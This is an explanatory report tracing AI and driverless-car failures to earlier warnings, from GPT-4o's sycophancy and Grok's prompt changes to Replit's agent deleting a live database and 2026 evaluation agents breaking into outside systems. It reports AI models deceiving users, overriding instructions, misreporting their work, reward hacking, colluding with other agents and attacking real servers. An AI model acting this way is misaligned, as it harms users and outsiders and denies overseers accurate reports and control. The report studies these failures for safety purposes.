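Users' own ratings can push it much further. The closest warning came in November 2024, five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users. Other language models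 rated its responses as those users might, and the researchers then trained it on the best and worst conversations.

They tried this in four settings, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds:

- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree even with extreme views.
- When users described harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
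- When a booking failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details about them and encouraged their harmful behavior, but treated most other users appropriately. The manipulative models often scored little worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

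This was still a laboratory result from a small model and simulated users, and in most of the experiments every user rewarded the harmful behavior. But Williams and colleagues had named the training signal, the kind of product and the resulting sycophancy, so their warning was much more precise than any of the risk lists.

### What OpenAI changed and why it released the update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

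The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the memory feature also made sycophancy worse. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

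Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported much the same cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They wrote that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI has not published experiments that separate the effects of the individual changes, so it is unclear how much the new signal contributed.

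Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from three main sources:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy for the release decision |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |

The accounts differ on how clearly the experts had recognized the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a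 formal objection, but if the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the failure by name before the release.

OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the test results and released the update because the trial users liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return each day, which had become an important measure of success. But the trial could not provide independent evidence about sycophancy, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also like a flattering model in a trial.

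OpenAI had named sycophancy as a risk in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had "an entire section" against it. The company also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process.

A basic test for sycophancy would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious to the public within two days. A standard test might have missed the worst behavior of the models that Williams and colleagues trained, because most users did not see it.

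OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, so the rollback removed the worst version but did not eliminate the sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat concerns about a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

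### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations about self-harm

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and began discussing suicide with it in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and helped him with his plans. He died on April 11, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the update cannot have caused his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

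Warnings about this harm go back to at least 2019. In a 2021 paper, Dinan and colleagues cite earlier work from that year on the danger that chatbots might agree with users' statements about harming themselves. They also list users saying they intend to harm themselves among the situations where a bad response could be life-threatening.

In 2020, other companies were already building products on OpenAI's language models, including Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology responded to questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Krueger later told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 also listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among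 the harmful content that an early version could produce.

*Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper about experts who had called for a pause in AI development, had already mentioned a person in Belgium who died by suicide, possibly after encouragement from a chatbot. Microsoft had also warned in February 2023 that long conversations could change how a chatbot behaved, though it was writing about Bing's tone, not self-harm. No earlier document cited here describes both parts of OpenAI's failure, a chatbot that responds safely to a suicidal user at first and then stops doing so.

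That gap may help explain why testing did not prevent the failure. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before a release. Such a test can show that a model recommends a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but not what it will do after weeks of conversation. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching users' conversations for signs of distress.

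### Grok's system prompt and image editor

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Changes to these instructions led to two failures in 2025.

On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without permission and bypassed its review process, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed that change on an employee acting without approval. The company therefore knew before the May incident that one person could alter Grok's political answers.

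In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that contained old instructions telling Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. As a result, it echoed extremist users. Microsoft had identified nearly the same problem in February 2023, when it found that Bing copied the tone of its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had failed on social media seven years before that.

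xAI had released Grok 3, the version in use that spring, without a system card. Its review process did not cover the May change, because someone had bypassed it. xAI has not explained what tests, if any, it ran on the July instructions.

Around the start of 2026, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. They posted large numbers of these pictures, often in reply to the women themselves. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X and xAI, Grok's developer, have not published a full postmortem, but the announcement implies that Grok had lacked an effective block.

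By this time, other developers treated both sexualized images and depictions of real people as routine risks. OpenAI warned in its October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 that image generators can default to sexualizing people, especially women, even when the prompt is harmless. To prevent images of public figures, it removed their names from prompts and checked the finished pictures. Raghavan, writing about Gemini in 2024, listed sexually explicit images and depictions of real people among the known problems of image generation.

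The most specific warning was in xAI's own usage policy, which prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The policy was already in place in August 2025, when a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok's new video generator had produced a topless video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI had prohibited such content but had not prevented users from generating it.

### Replit's deletion of a live database

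Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it repeatedly not to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself.

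Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the development database from the one that served customers, and added a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These repairs suggest that the deletion happened because an agent prone to mistakes had permission to alter live data. The agent also produced an explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behavior is poor evidence of what caused that behavior.

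In 2023, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, had listed "excessive agency" among the main risks for applications built on language models. One of its examples was a tool that only needed to read a database but also had permission to change and delete records. Lemkin's agent did need to make some changes, so the example isn't identical, but the fault and the kind of system are close enough for a specific match. Replit doesn't seem to have warned of this failure itself, and it has not published any earlier test for it.

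### The eight cases compared

The table gives the earliest specific warning found for each case, but a longer search could find an older one.

| Case | Risk domain named earlier | Risk type named earlier | Specific warning | Named by its own developer | Tested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility | Yes | Yes: toxic content | Yes, 2018 | In part | In part |
| Gemini's historical images | Yes | Yes: misrepresentation | Doubtful, October 2023 | None found | No |
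| Air Canada's refund advice | Yes | Yes: false information | Doubtful, December 2021 | None found | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Yes | Yes: overreliance | Yes, July 2021 | Yes | No |
| Grok's system prompt | Yes | Yes: toxic content | Yes, February 2023 (July failure) and February 2025 (May failure) | In part | No in May, unknown in July |
| Replit's database deletion | Yes | Yes: lack of robustness | Yes, 2023 | None found | Unknown |
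| ChatGPT and self-harm | Yes | Yes: toxic content | Yes, 2019 | Yes | In part |
| Grok's sexualized images | Yes | Yes: targeted manipulation, which includes sexual images | Yes, August 2025 | Yes | Unknown |

All eight failures match an earlier warning in both risk domain and risk type. Six also match a clear, specific warning, and the other two match a doubtful one. The developer had clearly named the risk in public in three cases and partly named it in two more. For Bing, the partial warning was Microsoft's acknowledgment that Tay had produced inappropriate responses. For the Grok prompt failure, it was the cofounder's statement about the unauthorized change in February. No developer is known to have tested fully for the failure that occurred.

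The choice of whose warnings count therefore matters more here than the level of match. Six to eight of the failures were anticipated at the specific level if anyone's warning counts, but only three to five if the warning must be the developer's own and public. Only one of the three clear warnings, on self-harm, comes from a system card. The other two come from the Model Spec and a usage policy, which set rules for what a product should not do or what users may not do with it. A stricter coder could exclude both, because a rule against some behavior is not quite a prediction that it will happen.

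Some other decisions are open to dispute. The two failures of Grok's system prompt had different causes, so a coder could count them separately, for a total of nine cases. Sycophancy could fall under overreliance, false information or an AI system's pursuit of the wrong goal, but earlier documents had named all three. A coder who required a warning about long conversations as well as self-harm would move the ChatGPT case to doubtful, leaving five clear matches.

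Coders could also disagree about whether a warning must describe the harm or the fault to count. Dinan and colleagues described the harm that Bing later caused, but not the role of long sessions. OpenAI's system card described the fault behind Gemini's images more closely than the harm. For GPT-4o, published research covered both, since Williams and colleagues had traced extreme sycophancy to training on users' ratings. But they did not predict that several changes that each looked harmless alone would combine to produce it.

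Hindsight may also account for some of the specific matches, because the search for warnings started from the failures. The same papers contain warnings that match none of the eight cases, such as Dinan and colleagues' concern about chatbots giving bad advice during fires and natural disasters.

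## Driverless-car failures traced to earlier warnings

Driverless-car failures are much more fully documented than chatbot failures. The cars log what their software registers from moment to moment, and outside investigators often see the logs, whereas chatbot developers explained most of their failures themselves, often in a few sentences.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates some crashes and publishes their probable causes without assigning blame. A company that recalls its cars or their software must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. California also requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through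 a Public Health Lens*). Many developers also write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and some publish reports based on them. An analyst can search these reports for warnings to compare with the official account of a crash.

Even mandatory reports can omit the most important fact about a crash. In 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

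### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

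| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, still not in the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Software planned to steer around it |
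| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Alarm sounded and software planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | Operator turned the wheel |

The software used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go. Each time it changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

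Uber's decisions about braking also contributed to the crash. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second for the operator to act. If the car could no longer avoid the collision by then, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had turned it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the woman in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

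The operator, the last safeguard, was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the driver's seat.

People had identified two of these links beforehand. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, a hazard its software could not predict, and some operators had encountered them on the road. Researchers had also shown since at least 1993 that people who supervise a reliable machine stop paying attention, a problem called automation complacency. The NTSB had found the same problem in the grounding of a passenger ship and, in 2017, in a car crash.

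Uber's engineers knew about the braking rule's limitation, since they had chosen the rule and relied on the operator to make up for it. No earlier warning found describes the remaining cause, software that loses track of a person's movement whenever it reclassifies them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep a person's previous positions and to account for jaywalking. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

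### Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash

On October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal. She passed in front of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

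| Seconds | What happened | What the robotaxi did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crossed the robotaxi's lane | Accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | Continued at about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane | Did not brake |
| −0.25 | The software detected something in the way | Ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a collision from the side |
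| 1.8 | The robotaxi stopped with her underneath | Started to pull over almost at once |
| 5.8 | Its wheels turned at different speeds | Began to stop again |
| 8.8 | It came to rest | Had dragged her about 20 feet |

The software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. After the impact, it misjudged her position and so registered a side collision. The robotaxi was supposed to respond to side collisions by pulling over to the outermost lane rather than making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on.

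Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. The firm thought a human driver probably could not have avoided her, but that an attentive driver would not have kept going after feeling an impact.

The earlier warnings relevant to this crash were mostly general. By 2018, NHTSA's voluntary guidance listed a car's behavior after a crash among 12 safety topics for developers to consider, which covers the right subject but not the specific danger. California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman argues that the robotaxi broke this rule by speeding up while the woman crossed its lane. Cruise's November 2022 safety report described pulling over as a safe response to certain malfunctions. None of the earlier documents found for this report warned that a robotaxi might pull over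 with a person underneath.

Cruise's staff thought it was unreasonable to expect the software to track the woman through such a crash. They called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Koopman replies that developers should not rely on their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable. A rule that the car must not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, would have covered this sequence and many others. Developers could have written that rule without predicting a hit-and-run driver, a badly tracked pedestrian and a map error on the same evening.

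Earlier complaints may even have made the injury worse. Smart Cities Dive reports that residents had complained about stranded Cruise cars almost since the service began in summer 2022. Koopman suggests that this criticism could have encouraged Cruise to program its cars to clear the road quickly. The published reviews do not establish whether it did.

The engineering review and a longer review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel are also a weak basis for concluding that nobody at Cruise foresaw the danger. Both left the company's safety practices out of their scope, and Cruise published the engineering review with many passages blacked out. Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was among the law firm's clients, and that the firm's report includes none of General Motors' internal discussions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company recalled 950 vehicles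 on November 2.

### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

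Waymo had reported the same failure to the federal government five months earlier. The Washington Times (2026) gives the dates from that filing. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles.

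The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also gives two possible reasons why the cars kept driving. The software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second fault differs from the first because the software may have detected the lane closure but treated something else as more dangerous. The filing describes the chain of events in much less detail than the Uber and Cruise investigations do.

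The June filing was a very specific warning from the developer, with a date and a description of the same failure in the same fleet. Waymo acted on it, but its corrections did not prevent the November entries. On November 20, the company announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The closed-lane filing listed 11 entries and had no final repair yet, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

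The defect described in June did not cover the failure to obey police signals, which was a separate problem. Whether the construction-zone failure was anticipated is better judged from the first entry into a construction zone, in Phoenix on April 11. NHTSA's 12 safety topics included detecting and responding to objects and events, but that would fit nearly any crash. No specific warning was found from before the Phoenix entry. Even so, a database that recorded each later entry separately would count the failure as one unforeseen incident and more than 20 anticipated ones.

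### Tesla's drivers and the warnings from investigators

Tesla's Autopilot steers and adjusts speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In May 2016, a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, while using Autopilot. The NTSB found that the causes included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. In 2017, it recommended that six manufacturers of such systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention and alert them if they weren't.

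In January 2018, another Tesla crashed in Culver City, California, and the NTSB again found inattention and overreliance. Two months later, Uber's operator was watching her phone before the crash in Tempe. The 2017 recommendation described the cause of the Culver City crash for the same kind of system and proposed a remedy. It fits Tempe less closely, because there a paid operator was supervising an experimental car.

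Tesla had named the risk type in its own filings before 93% of its incidents, so such crashes can't have much surprised the company or investigators. The table compares one of these crashes with the other three cases.

| Case | Harm named earlier | Fault named earlier | Closest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Culver City, January 2018 | Yes | Yes | NTSB recommendation, 2017 |
| Uber, March 2018 | Yes | In part | Uber's operator training; research on inattention |
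| Cruise, October 2023 | None found | Only in general terms | NHTSA guidance on behavior after a crash |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the cause was the same as in spring | Waymo's recall report, June 2026 |

Outsiders could warn about inattentive drivers because people behave similarly when they supervise ships, aircraft and factory equipment. Uber's tracking fault and Cruise's collision rules were details of private software that would have been hard to describe without knowing the design. A search of public documents will probably underestimate what people knew about these faults.

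### Miles driven and the rate of harm

None of these cases shows whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. That depends on exposure, which for cars usually means the distance they travel:

number of incidents = incidents per mile × miles driven

If a company's cars drive ten times as far and have half as many incidents per mile, the company will have five times as many incidents. Its cars are safer, but they will look more dangerous in a database that counts only incidents.

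The share of failures that nobody foresaw is no guide to overall safety. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to an analysis that Fortune covered that November. At that rate, if human drivers had 100 injury crashes over some distance, all of familiar kinds, Waymo's cars would have 18. Even if half of those 18 were of a kind that nobody had foreseen, Waymo's cars would still have 82 fewer crashes than the human drivers.

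The crash rate misses some dangers too. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, so they don't add to a count of injury crashes, although a car driving at speed among road workers could easily kill someone. An average over all driving can also hide a weakness in one rare situation. The 82% figure comes from Waymo and covers a period that ended before the November entries.

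### Following failures through phases

Few other uses of AI have a reliable measure of exposure. Nobody knows how many conversations led to each harmful chatbot answer in the databases, or how many fake videos people made for each recorded fraud. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, propose borrowing a method from public health. During an epidemic, officials rarely know the true number of infections, but they can still judge whether an outbreak is growing or under control. The proposal sorts each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

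1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case.
2. Rare occurrence: isolated cases have appeared.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and with less harm.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work and incidents are infrequent.

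A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The researchers choose a phase by adjusting incident counts for late reporting, exposure and media attention, then looking for changes over time.

They tested the method on self-driving cars because California's mandatory reports provide an independent check. The AIID listed 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. From 2019 on, it never recorded more than four in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

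The researchers also assigned a phase to each month, once from the AIID and once from the state's reports. The two phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months, which put those months in the first phase, while the state received at least one report every month. The exact figures may be off, because the paper counts 85 months in a period that lasted 74 by its own dates.

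From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The decline was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. They tried this by reading the AIID reports, excluding those on Tesla, whose cars had human supervision. They found three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that ended Cruise's service. These dates mark changes in how many driverless cars were on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that the dates do not show changes in the risk per car. They had also analyzed California's data, so this was not a blind test of what experts could learn from the AIID alone.

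The first phase matters most for measuring anticipation, because a warning issued then cannot rely on an earlier incident of the same type. Waymo's construction-zone failures left that phase by April 11, 2026. The company's corrections may have seemed to control them over the summer, but the November entries would make them an unmitigated type again. By then, the useful question was whether the repair had worked, which could not be determined from a list of known risks.

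## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their AI agents, the agents broke into the computer systems of outside organizations. They harmed outsiders by copying private data, deleting records and running their own code on other companies' servers.

An agent is a language model that uses a computer to carry out a task in many steps. Developers test how well their models can hack to learn what safeguards to add before release. To measure a model's full ability, they turn off the protections that normally block hacking and rely on a sealed test environment to contain the model. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model must break into a practice computer and find a secret piece of text.

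Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by an Anthropic model in one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts detailed enough to compare each part of the failures with earlier warnings.

### Anthropic's four incidents

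All four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

The first incident was in January 2026, and the other three took place between April and July.

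| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | As a real company that the exercise included |
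| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an outside company's system | As a simulation, until it recognized the company and stopped |

Anthropic found these incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its transcripts, which record a model's actions and written reasoning during a run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 runs. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

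The January incident came to light in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The January break-in happened six months before OpenAI's July attack, but nobody knew about it until August, so it could not have served as a warning. A database that orders incidents by when the harm began would still show it as a precedent.

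### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to "a model alignment failure", in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The company wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably" given its instructions, that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognized a real target.

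Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, added two alignment problems to the operational one. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, because they rested on what Claude had written in its reasoning. Several experiments had given the company reason to doubt it:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions.
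- They replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility more often, but its actions hardly changed. It mostly stood down only when a message said outright that the target was on the public internet.
- They replayed the moment when the research model had stopped its attack. It backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

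Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. The evidence for recklessness is strong because it comes from what the models did. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own statements, because Anthropic's tools for inspecting its internal state gave only weak signs that it did.

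The new explanation also changes which earlier documents count as warnings. The closest warnings would be in ordinary security advice if the fault was a misconfigured connection, but in research on AI behavior and Anthropic's system cards if the fault was the model's willingness to attack systems that might be real.

### Known behavior in an untested situation

Anthropic writes that the incidents were more severe than anything in its earlier system cards but "do not represent categorically new failure modes". It also writes of its pre-release testing that "it did not anticipate them". Both statements can be true, because a developer can know that a model is sometimes reckless without knowing which situations will make it dangerous.

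Anthropic had never tested this situation, in which the exercise gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and the task had no intended solution within its scope.

Claude could have misread its surroundings because the evidence was mixed. It had been told there was no internet, but many of the systems it reached looked genuine. Realism alone would not have shown that they were real, because designers of hacking exercises add realistic details on purpose.

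The models had a reason to look elsewhere because they could not solve their tasks. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. A model that was unable to finish or stop could still continue by treating the next machine it found as part of the exercise.

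A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four steps of finding its target gone. The explanation fits the Mythos 5 incident less well, because Anthropic is unsure whether that exercise was unsolvable. Its designers may have intended the model to publish a malicious package inside the simulation.

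Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with both features and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside a test. The newer models also took severe actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But they did not improve on every earlier model, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severe actions in only 21% and 22% of runs.

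By contrast, only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. Anthropic found the behavior easily once it knew which situation to build, which suggests that the break-ins were rare mainly because the situation was rare.

There had also been a faint warning during training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model worse. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' vague unease.

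### OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated with each other without permission, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

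The Hugging Face attack was much larger than Anthropic's incidents, each of which involved a single model working alone. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents communicated with one another and 700 worked together against Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that, between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

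The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI identifies four kinds of behavior that contributed:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend
- Persistence with tasks that appeared impossible
- Unauthorized communication between agents
- Adoption of other agents' goals

Unsolvable tasks were again important. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed it would not be enough. OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

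OpenAI found that its training had probably encouraged some of this behavior. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and so did serious cases of unauthorized communication. The model sometimes received a reward after cheating. Some agents, however, read the other agents' messages, described the plan as unethical and refused to join the attack.

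### What OpenAI noticed in May and June

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. But its technical report shows that some staff had seen parts of this before July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed then |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody |
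| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
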